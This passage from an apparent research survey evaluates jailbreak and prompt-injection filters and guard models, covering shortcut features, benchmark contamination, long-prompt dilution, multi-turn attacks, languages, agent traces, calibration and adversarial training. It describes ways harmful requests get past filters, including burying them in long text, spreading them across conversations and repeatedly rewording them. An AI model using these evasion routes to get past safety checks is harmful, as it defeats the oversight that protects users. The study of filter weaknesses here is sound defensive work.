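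Filters can also block too many harmless prompts from a new dataset. In the dataset-to-dataset tests in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a trained classifier had a mean FPR of 47% and a mean FNR of 17%. Comparing each prompt with typical examples instead lowered the FPR to 33% but raised the FNR to 26%. Whether a filter blocks too much or too little on a new source seems to depend on its training sources.

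### How much of the drop comes from recognising the source

An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives fairly direct evidence that probes can learn a dataset's style. A language model replaced the harmful content in prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When the language model then paraphrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The paraphrases kept the same meaning, so the probes must have been reacting to the phrasing.

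They also trained naive Bayes classifiers that only counted words and short phrases. Most of these were more than 95% accurate on held-out texts from the same sources. Since such simple classifiers do well on this test, a probe's high accuracy on it is little evidence that the probe has learned anything about harm.

Fomin looked for source-dependent features in a different way. He trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, then compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset. A feature's retention is its lowest ratio:

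rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 0.2 without Mosscap and more than 0.2 in every other run. Its retention is then 0.1. A negative retention means the weight changed sign when some dataset was missing.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or lower. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%. The share also depends on how many features are included. With the cut-off at 0.5, it is 25% for the top 20 and 43% for the top 200.

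Of Llama's 14 low-retention features, 8 were not much more common in harmful texts than in harmless ones, so a developer might have been suspicious of them anyway. The other 6 were at least 1.5 times as common in harmful texts and would have looked like good evidence of harm. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains instructions planted in tool output, a feature that detects them may lose its weight when that dataset is left out of training, even if it would work on new attacks of the same kind. A feature's weight can also fall because training gives more weight to a correlated feature. Retention probably still measures something useful, because Fomin found that high-retention features separated harmful from harmless texts better and were active at more similar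 rates across datasets. But he calculated these two measures on the same collection of datasets as retention.

He also used retention to change explanations of single decisions. The usual contribution of a feature is its activation zⱼ times its weight wⱼ, and the adjusted contribution is

zⱼ · wⱼ · rⱼ

The adjustment multiplies each feature's contribution to the score by its retention. For example, an email-format feature that contributes 3 points with a retention of 0.1 would fall to 0.3, and would rank below a secrecy feature that contributes 1 point with a retention of 0.9, which would fall only to 0.9. The adjustment changed which features were in the top 20 for 98.1% of 1,000 sampled texts. Features that moved down had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that moved up, but this difference follows almost automatically from multiplying by retention. Fomin left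 the question of whether the new lists help people understand the filter better to future work.

The adjusted contributions show which of the original contributions are likely to generalise to other datasets. They no longer add up to the probe's score, so they don't explain how the probe produced it. A developer who wants to know why the filter blocked a harmless email needs the original list, because the email format may have caused the block.

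Fomin's results don't support the conclusion that shortcut features cause the drop under LODO. When he removed all 14 from the Llama probe, the average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. He suggests that other features carry the same information, and he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, so thousands of small source-dependent features might still together contribute to the drop. But a change of 0.001 gives no reason to think that removing the most conspicuous ones will help.

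Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last in this table on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in the overall LODO result |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier so that its features do not reveal the source | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions that best predict the source | −1.75 points |
| Giving texts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 point |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 points |
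| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balancing harmful and harmless texts | 0.0 or −0.1 points, depending on the version |
| Removing the 22 low-retention features | +0.7 points |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. He did not try every setting, and the result of the first remedy varied with the random seed.

The attempt to remove the 16 directions that identify the source is the most informative, because it raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of prompt injections in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify the source seem to carry some of the information about harm. In InjecAgent, the planted instructions make the texts harmful and also help identify their source. Removing all information about the source will therefore also remove some evidence of harm.

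Recognising wholly harmful or wholly harmless sources can't fully explain the accuracy gap. Half the texts in jayavibhav are harmful, so knowing only that a text came from it is no help in guessing its label, yet accuracy on that dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Across the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, Fomin puts the average gap at 12.5 points. The probes must also have learned patterns that separate harmful from harmless texts within one dataset but not elsewhere, such as its creators' templates or labelling rules.

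Poor calibration may explain some of the drop in overall AUC. Under LODO, each dataset's scores come from a different probe, so a harmful text can rank too low because its probe gives low scores to everything. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But differences between probes can't explain the AUC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, because one probe scored all the texts in that dataset.

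David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success by changing the probe's input. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the language model to classify the message, then trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. Under LODO on 13 datasets, this raised average AUC by up to about 4 points and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, worked about as well as asking whether they were malicious.

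The meaning of the labels did matter at a strict threshold. With the FPR at 1%, the Llama probe caught 31% of harmful texts on average without an instruction, 51% with the meaningful labels and 23% with "A" and "B". Results at a single threshold are noisy, but the meaningful labels did better than "A" and "B" on all nine datasets with harmful texts. David and Fomin do not claim to eliminate the gap, and even with the meaningful labels the probe missed about half the harmful texts from new sources.

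### Released filters on newly written prompts

A LODO test requires retraining the filter with one dataset left out, which people outside the company usually can't do. They can instead write new prompts and compare the filter's scores on them with its scores on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this for ten guard models, using 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts but the largest drop on the new ones, at 57.2 points. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points.

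| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Accuracy on all harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

These figures are hard to compare because about 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. Across both sets, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of the harmful prompts and allowed 97.3% of the harmless ones. If those rates had been the same in each set, its accuracy would still have dropped from 51% to 27%, which is nearly the whole drop that Young found.

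The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives a drop of only about 3 points, so most of its 57-point drop must have another cause. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, so it caught at most 36% of the harmful ones. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, far too small to explain the drop.

The models with the smallest drops may not generalise better. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B correctly classified only about two-thirds of harmless prompts, and blocking too much hardly lowers a filter's score on a test with just 10 harmless prompts.

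Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the Brazilian technology company Quickium, report an even more extreme result in *GuardNet*. They compared their own filter with several released ones, including ProtectAI v2, a 184-million-parameter detector of prompt attacks. ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had generated for the company, but 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors, half of which are harmful. The researchers concluded that ProtectAI v2 had memorised public attacks, since their 50 prompts overlapped with public data.

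ProtectAI v2's F1 of zero means that it caught no harmful prompts at the threshold used. The paper describes its F1 scores as the highest over all thresholds, but this can't be right for ProtectAI v2, because half of the 200 prompts were harmful and blocking them all would give an F1 of 0.667. The detector's AUC was 0.600, so it still ranked harmful prompts slightly better than chance. GuardNet's own F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71, barely above the score for blocking everything. At the threshold that gave 0.71, it wrongly flagged 53% of harmless prompts.

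### Contamination, difficulty and definitions of harm

A filter may score worse on new prompts than on old ones because it saw the old ones in training, which researchers call benchmark contamination. The new prompts may also be harder, or they may have been labelled using a different definition of "harmful". If the new prompts are simply harder, the old scores are still valid for easier prompts, whereas contamination makes the old scores unreliable even for those.

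Young suggests contamination as a possible reason for Qwen3Guard's drop but says the results can't prove it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, could check for contamination directly in PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector whose developers have published its training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for language models that use tools. PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every text Liu tried.

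PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 texts from BIPIA. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data but none from the test half. Having seen the exact attacks made little difference, since PIGuard caught 97.9% when Liu included those attacks and 95.1% when he left them out. PIGuard benefited instead from training on texts built in the same way, with similar attacks inserted into similar emails and tables. A search for exact copies would not have flagged the test half, even though it was no more a test on new data than a random split.

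Liu also tested PIGuard on attacks from its training data in a new setting. The training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks as short prompts, and Liu placed the attacks inside the output of tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the texts with the other 9 attacks. With so few attacks in the second group, the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from training on the attacks, but it shows no sign of a large one.

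A high score doesn't necessarily indicate contamination either. Another detector, from Horizon-Labs, had the best results on both of Liu's tool-use benchmarks, and he found no overlap between those benchmarks and the training sources he checked, though its training data did contain many texts of the same general form. Across all fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so a detector's rank on BIPIA was almost no help in predicting its rank on AgentDojo. Rankings by FPR were more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two tool-use benchmarks.

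Difficulty probably explains a good part of Young's result. Most of the public prompts were openly harmful requests, well-known jailbreaks or ordinary conversation, while many of the new ones presented a harmful aim as normal professional work. The ten guard models misclassified an average of 96.8% of the 28 business prompts. Contamination should affect models differently, depending on what data each developer had collected, so a nearly universal failure suggests that the cause lies in the prompts or their labels. Young also notes that the new prompts may be biased towards attacks expected to succeed.

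The labels are also a problem because they depend on the study's definition of harm. One of Young's examples of a harmful prompt comes from someone who claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. The sender could be a fraudster or a new employee. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.89), but a filter trained under another policy might be right to allow the message.

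A difference in definitions explains ProtectAI v2's collapse better than memorisation does. Fomin found that the detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password, but none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. The harmful prompts in JBB-Behaviors are also plain requests. A detector built to recognise attempts to manipulate a model is not designed to flag someone who openly asks for malware, whether or not it has memorised anything. The test by Neves and colleagues shows that ProtectAI v2 is unsuited to catching plain harmful requests, and an operator who relied on it alone would be badly protected, but the test is weak evidence of how well the detector generalises at its own task.

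Differences in definitions may also account for part of Fomin's gap. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that the standard datasets for prompt injection each cover a different part of the problem. Mosscap's harmful texts are attempts to obtain a password, while some of deepset's are attempts to introduce political bias. A classifier trained without one of these datasets has no examples showing that the dataset's creators count such texts as harmful. Some of its errors under LODO therefore come from the missing definition, and better generalisation would not remove them.

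A better version of Young's comparison would separate the explanations. Researchers could write new prompts in the same style as the public ones, with the same share of harmful prompts, and label both sets under the filter's own policy. If the filter scored about as well on the new prompts, memorising the old ones could not have contributed much to its score. Researchers could then make the new prompts gradually harder and see where the filter starts to fail. This would take a few thousand prompts rather than 145, because each level of difficulty needs enough harmless texts to measure the FPR.

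Some developers have started using stricter tests on their own products. *Gate AI* (2026) evaluates its own detector on 16 benchmarks, using the same threshold for all of them. Its checks include LODO and a second test that keeps near-duplicates on the same side of each split, but its headline figures come from a random split.

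## Tests on long prompts, conversations and other forms of input

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing changes the source of a filter's input texts, but in use their form changes too. A filter trained on short questions may have to check a question attached to an entire code base, or a conversation that becomes harmful only in its sixth message.

### The data behind the Gemini probes

The most detailed study of this problem is by Kramár and colleagues. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers deliberately made the training, validation and test data different from one another.

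The training set contained 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. Only 41 were multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several messages. The ordinary harmless traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The researchers used only prompts unrelated to programming for validation and only prompts about programming for testing. Very long prompts appeared only in the test. To make them, the researchers attached public code repositories to short requests, which brought the harmless ones to more than 900,000 tokens on average. They put the attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

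The validation data determined the threshold. The researchers chose the one that minimised

Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for the false positive rate (FPR) on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the FPR on hard negatives, such as a question about how hackers broke into Equifax in 2017. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues justify these weights on the grounds that attacks are rare, and they accept that the filter will sometimes block a legitimate security question.

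These weights affect the results substantially. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1, which the researchers raised to 5 because the probes were missing so many. With the earlier weight, the probe they eventually selected missed 39.4% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26.3%, but flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts instead of 1.2%.

### Turning token scores into one score

A probe gets a separate vector of activations for every token, so it has to combine many token scores into one. Let sⱼ be the score of token j in a prompt of n tokens. Some probes also learn a number aⱼ that determines the token's weight.

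| Method | Score of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ sⱼ |
| Attention | Σ exp(aⱼ)·sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ) |
| Maximum | maxⱼ sⱼ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest value of Σ exp(aⱼ)·sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ) over any ten consecutive tokens |

Except in the simplest probes, a small neural network first transforms the activations. The probe then calculates several sets of scores, called heads, and adds up their results.

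Suppose a prompt contains an attack of 1,000 tokens that score +4 each, and its other 99,000 tokens score −1 each. The mean is −0.95, so a filter with a threshold of 0 allows the prompt. The mean is positive only if the attack makes up more than a fifth of the tokens. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because a completely harmless prompt would score −1, only 0.05 lower. A cascade, which passes uncertain cases to a larger model, wouldn't help much either, because it would have to pass on nearly every long prompt.

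Attention solves the problem if each attack token gets more than about 25 times the weight of each non-attack token. In a prompt of a million tokens, each attack token would need about 250 times the weight. Training only on short prompts does little to push a probe towards such extreme ratios.

The maximum is +4 however long the prompt is, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If a prompt contains 10,000 independent windows of text and each misfires with a probability of 0.00001, the chance of at least one false alarm is

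1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

With 100 windows it would be only 0.1%, so a threshold that works well on short prompts can be unusable on long ones. Real windows overlap and often contain similar text, so their errors aren't independent and the true rate would usually be lower than calculated.

Rolling means remove some of these false alarms. If one stray token scores +8 and its nine neighbours each score −1, their equally weighted mean is −0.1, while ten attack tokens in a row still have a mean of +4. Averaging protects against isolated errors, but not against a harmless passage that resembles an attack throughout.

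### Results on long prompts

The results of Kramár and colleagues follow this arithmetic closely. All the probes in this table learned from short prompts unless it states otherwise.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
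| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Maximum, usual number of heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.9% | 9.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

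The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, although it caught 86% of short ones. The maximum probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged most harmless long prompts. A probe using rolling means avoided both failures, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further tests.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit into the memory of the processors that train the probe, so the researchers had to build a system for loading them. The cost matters most to a developer who wants to try many designs. The researchers tried about 2,500 with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The final probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. The search used feedback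 from some long prompts, although the researchers trained the probe only on short ones.

The researchers also tested the probes on public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same distribution, using the model Gemma-2 9B. Plain attention had a median AUC of 0.983, slightly above the 0.979 of rolling means, so an ordinary test like this would not have shown that attention needed replacing.

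The large difference between the two maximum probes is harder to explain. More heads give more opportunities for a stray high score, but chance may also have contributed. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The validation data contained only short prompts, so they couldn't use it to reject a version that did badly on long ones. On the test data, the best version was often much better than the one they had kept. D'Amour and colleagues had the same problem with BERT.

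The results are strong evidence that pooling matters, but the uncertainty is too wide to rank the best classifiers reliably. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the rolling-means probe beat the mean probe every time and plain attention more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's probe only 51% of the time. The rolling-means probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.53% for AlphaEvolve's probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction.

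### What the cascade adds

The cascade with the lowest error sends about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though an appendix to the paper puts the figure at about 3%. One setting had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error rises again when Flash receives more cases than in the best setting, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

The error bars for most settings overlap here too. The researchers also chose the best settings using the test data, which could make the cascade look slightly better than it would be on new data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. The improvement is in the overall weighted error, so it doesn't show whether the cascade catches more multi-turn attacks.

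### Conversations

Better pooling solved most of the problem with length, but multi-turn attacks remained hard to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of them, compared with 9% of short attacks, and training on long prompts didn't help. This is probably because the harm in these conversations comes from how the messages fit together, so no short passage needs to look dangerous. The 41 training examples may also have been too few for the probe to learn this pattern.

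Of the probes that flagged at most half of the harmless conversations, the one that caught the most multi-turn attacks missed 15% of the attacks and flagged 25% of the harmless conversations. Another probe used an exponential moving average, a method from researchers at Anthropic in which each new token's score makes up half of the running average. It missed 5% of the attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. These harmless conversations were hard negatives that discussed security without becoming malicious. Every reported rate for them is a multiple of 1/61, so the test probably contained 61 of them. Flash would then have raised 12 false alarms and the selected probe 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

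*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares three filters on conversations written by people. Llama Guard 3-1B had an AUC of 0.695, and the smallest Qwen3Guard had 0.997. The paper's own model, trained only on synthetic conversations, had 0.919. A small guard model can evidently handle conversations, but the near-perfect score may also mean that the test is easy. The paper excludes another collection from its main comparison because length is a confounder in it. If harmful conversations are longer than harmless ones, a filter can do well by counting messages, but this shortcut would fail with real users.

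### Guard models and diluted evidence

A guard model could in principle pick out a harmful passage from any amount of harmless text, because it doesn't average the scores of tokens in a fixed way. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested this by inserting harmful and harmless texts into Wikipedia passages and increasing the total length from about 250 words to 32,000. Across 15 guard models and settings, the share of harmful texts detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless texts allowed fell by only 1.3 points. An operator who watched only for false alarms would therefore hardly notice the failure.

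| Guard model | Harmful texts detected at 250 words | At 4,000 words | At 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Some of WildGuard's collapse came instead from outputs that were not valid verdicts, which the researchers counted as errors. These made up about 40% of its outputs at 32,000 words.

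Chen and colleagues separated the effect of dilution from that of length by filling the same space with copies of the harmful text. Average detection fell from 85% to 68%, versus a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless, so most of the loss comes from dilution. In the six guard models they examined internally, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the total length grew, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe". Removing the filler raised detection from 48% to 70%, but detection dropped to 24% when the researchers kept the same amount of text and chose it at random from the filler, so shortening the input isn't enough by itself.

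The simplest remedy is to split the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words and block the whole text if the guard model flags any chunk. With the best chunk size for each text length, the average F1 of the six models rose from 65 to 82. This method amounts to taking a maximum, so longer texts are more likely to be wrongly blocked. If a guard model wrongly flags 0.1% of chunks, a text of 125 chunks has about a 12% chance of a false alarm. The main test probably understates this problem, because Chen and colleagues had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a set of guard models flagged as unsafe. Chunking also raised F1 by 12 to 24 points when they used chat logs, source code or Chinese text as filler. F1 on these test sets doesn't measure how serious a problem false alarms would be in traffic where harmful text is very rare.

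Splitting can also separate a passage from the context that gives it meaning. For example, "About two spoonfuls, mixed into the food" could end up in a different chunk from the question it answers.

### Languages

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes guard models that give a text a higher unsafe score just because it isn't in the Latin script. Its developers built multilingual training data to break this association, and they track false positives and false negatives separately on about 29,000 prompt-output pairs in 17 languages. Separate counts help because a change of language can shift all the scores in one direction, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 fit this pattern, since both recall and the false positive rate were lower in the seven other languages than in English. A separate threshold for each language would correct such a shift,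 but it would not correct a drop in how well the filter ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Comparing AUCs across languages would show whether there is such a drop.

Developers cannot collect moderation data in every language, so they rely on transfer between related ones. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and translates the training data into 13 widely used languages, one or two from each cluster. It then fine-tunes a multilingual encoder as a filter, which is meant to cover the remaining languages without any training examples in them.

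In 22 of the 61 language model configurations tested in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), harmful prompts succeeded more easily in English than in languages with little training data. The paper covers ten languages and studies the models' own refusals rather than separate filters. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results. Tests of filters could have the same problem, because a mistranslated harmful prompt may no longer be harmful, and the filter would then be right to allow it.

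### Replies from a different model

A filter that checks replies may also have to work with a language model whose style it has never seen. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested older guard models on ten language models' replies to adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 60.0 on replies from Llama 2 and 91.2 on replies from Starling. WildGuard's F1 varied less, from 80.0 to 94.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models do worse if their training replies come from a single language model, and WildGuard's training replies were more varied.

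That explanation fits poorly with Llama Guard's results, since it learned from replies by Llama models and still did worst on Llama 2. Eight of the nine guard models had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's replies. A more likely cause is that Llama 2 refused more often, which left fewer harmful replies to find. F1 falls as harmful replies become rarer, even if recall and FPR stay the same. For example, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% FPR has an F1 of 92 if half the replies are harmful, but only 63 if one in twenty is. Recall and FPR for each language model would show how much of the difference in F1 comes from higher error rates on Llama 2's replies.

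The evidence of a fault was clearer when Liu and colleagues replaced the reply with a single space. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave this empty reply a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one. It was largely classifying the prompt, even though it was instructed to classify the reply.

### Agents and changed policies

Language models increasingly work as agents that call other software, read the results and decide what to do next. The record of an agent's actions looks very different from a chat. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as a conversation, as the record of one agent and as the record of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on these versions and the original prompts and replies.

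| Guard model | F1 on agent records (ATBench) | F1 on policy violations (PolicyGuardBench) | F1 on user-written policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| The same model trained on all versions, with the ordinary loss | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG-4B, specialised in agents | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, specialised in policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |

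UniGuard's average gain over Qwen3Guard is 45 points, and about 32 of them come from varied training data with the ordinary loss. The rest come from two additions to the loss. One trains the model to give similar internal vectors to different versions of the same case, and the other improves calibration. F1 on ordinary prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points on average.

A filter that blocked every agent record would have an F1 of about 67, slightly above UniGuard's. Roughly half the records must be unsafe, because Qwen3Guard apparently labelled nearly all of them safe and its calibration results imply an accuracy of only about 51% or less. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic records may be simpler than those of real agents, and they don't claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new tools or kinds of harm.

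An operator can change the policy applied to the same text. *LPG* (2026) tests whether guard models use the rules they receive. The test starts with texts that break a rule, then removes only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, gave the correct new verdict in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built for user-written policies, did so in only 36%.

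DynaGuard's low score suggests that it learned which kinds of text are usually forbidden and gives too little weight to the specific rules. If so, an operator who wants to permit something that most policies forbid would get false positives that rewriting the policy might not fix. The 64% for Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret, because its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9 and a model that labels most texts safe could do fairly well on this test without using the policy.

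### Confidence on unfamiliar input

Cascades rely on the filter being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by how confident the filter was, then calculate

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy in Bₘ − average confidence in Bₘ|

where N is the total number of verdicts. If a filter is always 95% confident but right only 80% of the time, its ECE is 15 points.

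Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average ECE among the models was 14.4 points for prompts and 11.4 for replies, and most models were overconfident. The error also varied greatly between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4 points on one set of prompts and 33.8 on another.

This variation makes calibration hard to repair afterwards, because a single correction can't work well if the filter is overconfident by different amounts on different kinds of text. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant T, which changes the confidence but not which label scores higher. When Liu and colleagues chose T on XSTest and applied it elsewhere, WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4 to 14.0 points, and one guard model's ECE on replies rose from 11.4 to 14.5. Another method,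 which corrects the scores using the model's output on a blank text, slightly improved Llama Guard 3's calibration on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4 to 24.1.

Newer guard models have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for LLaDA-Guard. It also gives an example in which moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request reversed the verdict of ordinary guard models. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard model they tested had an ECE above 30 points on at least one of the three benchmarks in the table above.

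UniGuard's ECE was between 6 and 10 points on all three. UniGuard's calibration loss compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability the model gives to the correct label on the other versions, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Without this loss, ECE rose by 19 to 28 points, and temperature scaling removed only part of the increase.

Better calibration also let the model classify more cases by itself. With the calibration loss, UniGuard classified 73% of agent records and deferred the rest. Without it, the model classified only 34%, although its F1 on those was higher. An operator would have to weigh the lower F1 with the calibration loss against sending two-thirds of records to a person or a larger model without it.

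## Tests by people and models that push against the filter

The changes in length, language and format described so far happen without anyone looking for the filter's errors. A low average error rate offers much less protection against someone who searches for those errors to get a harmful request past the filter.

Suppose a filter misses 1% of the harmful requests in a test set. If someone keeps rewording a blocked request and each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent. The filter may block some requests however they are worded, which lowers the chance of success, but a person can raise it by using the failed versions to choose the next one.

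The false negative rate (FNR) is an average over the harmful texts in some collection. Worst-case performance depends on whether the filter lets through any harmful text at all. This matters because an adversary searches for the filter's errors instead of sending typical traffic. A mistake that affects one text in a million hardly changes the FNR, but an adversary needs only one such text.

### Adversarial training

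In adversarial training, developers train a classifier, have people or programs search for texts it gets wrong, add those texts to the training data with the correct labels, and train again. They can repeat this as often as they like. Unlike ordinary hard negatives, the new examples depend on the current classifier's mistakes.

Nobody can check every possible text, so researchers use two substitutes for the worst-case error. The first is the error rate on a set of adversarial examples. This rate means little for the classifier used to build the set, because the attackers kept only texts that fooled it, so its error rate is 100%. The second is the number of minutes or attempts needed to find a new error, which depends on the attackers' skill and tools and on what they count as an error.

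Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this kind for moderation in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They trained BERT on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would classify as safe. They retrained it after every 1,000 successes, for three rounds. For comparison, they collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who were not trying to fool a classifier.

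The crowdworkers quickly found that the classifier relied on profanity. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages but in only 2.6% of the adversarial ones in the first round and 1.2% in the third. The adversarial messages also used the word "not" and figures of speech more often. On adversarial messages from all three rounds, the final classifier had an F1 of 67.6, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the ordinary messages. Its F1 on the original Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0. The crowdworkers' average scores also fell from round to round, so errors had become harder to find.

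Three rounds of collecting adversarial examples may be too few. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work with one to three rounds fixed some kinds of error but did not necessarily help on tests that weren't adversarial. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds on the task of judging whether one text follows from another. The resulting models made 26% fewer errors on a test set compiled by experts than models trained on ordinary examples. The adversarial examples were also more varied than the ordinary ones and contained fewer accidental cues to the label.

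### Redwood's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a much lower error rate. They were interested in future systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. As a stand-in, they chose a task that ordinary people could judge easily. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a classifier has to reject any continuation in which someone is injured.

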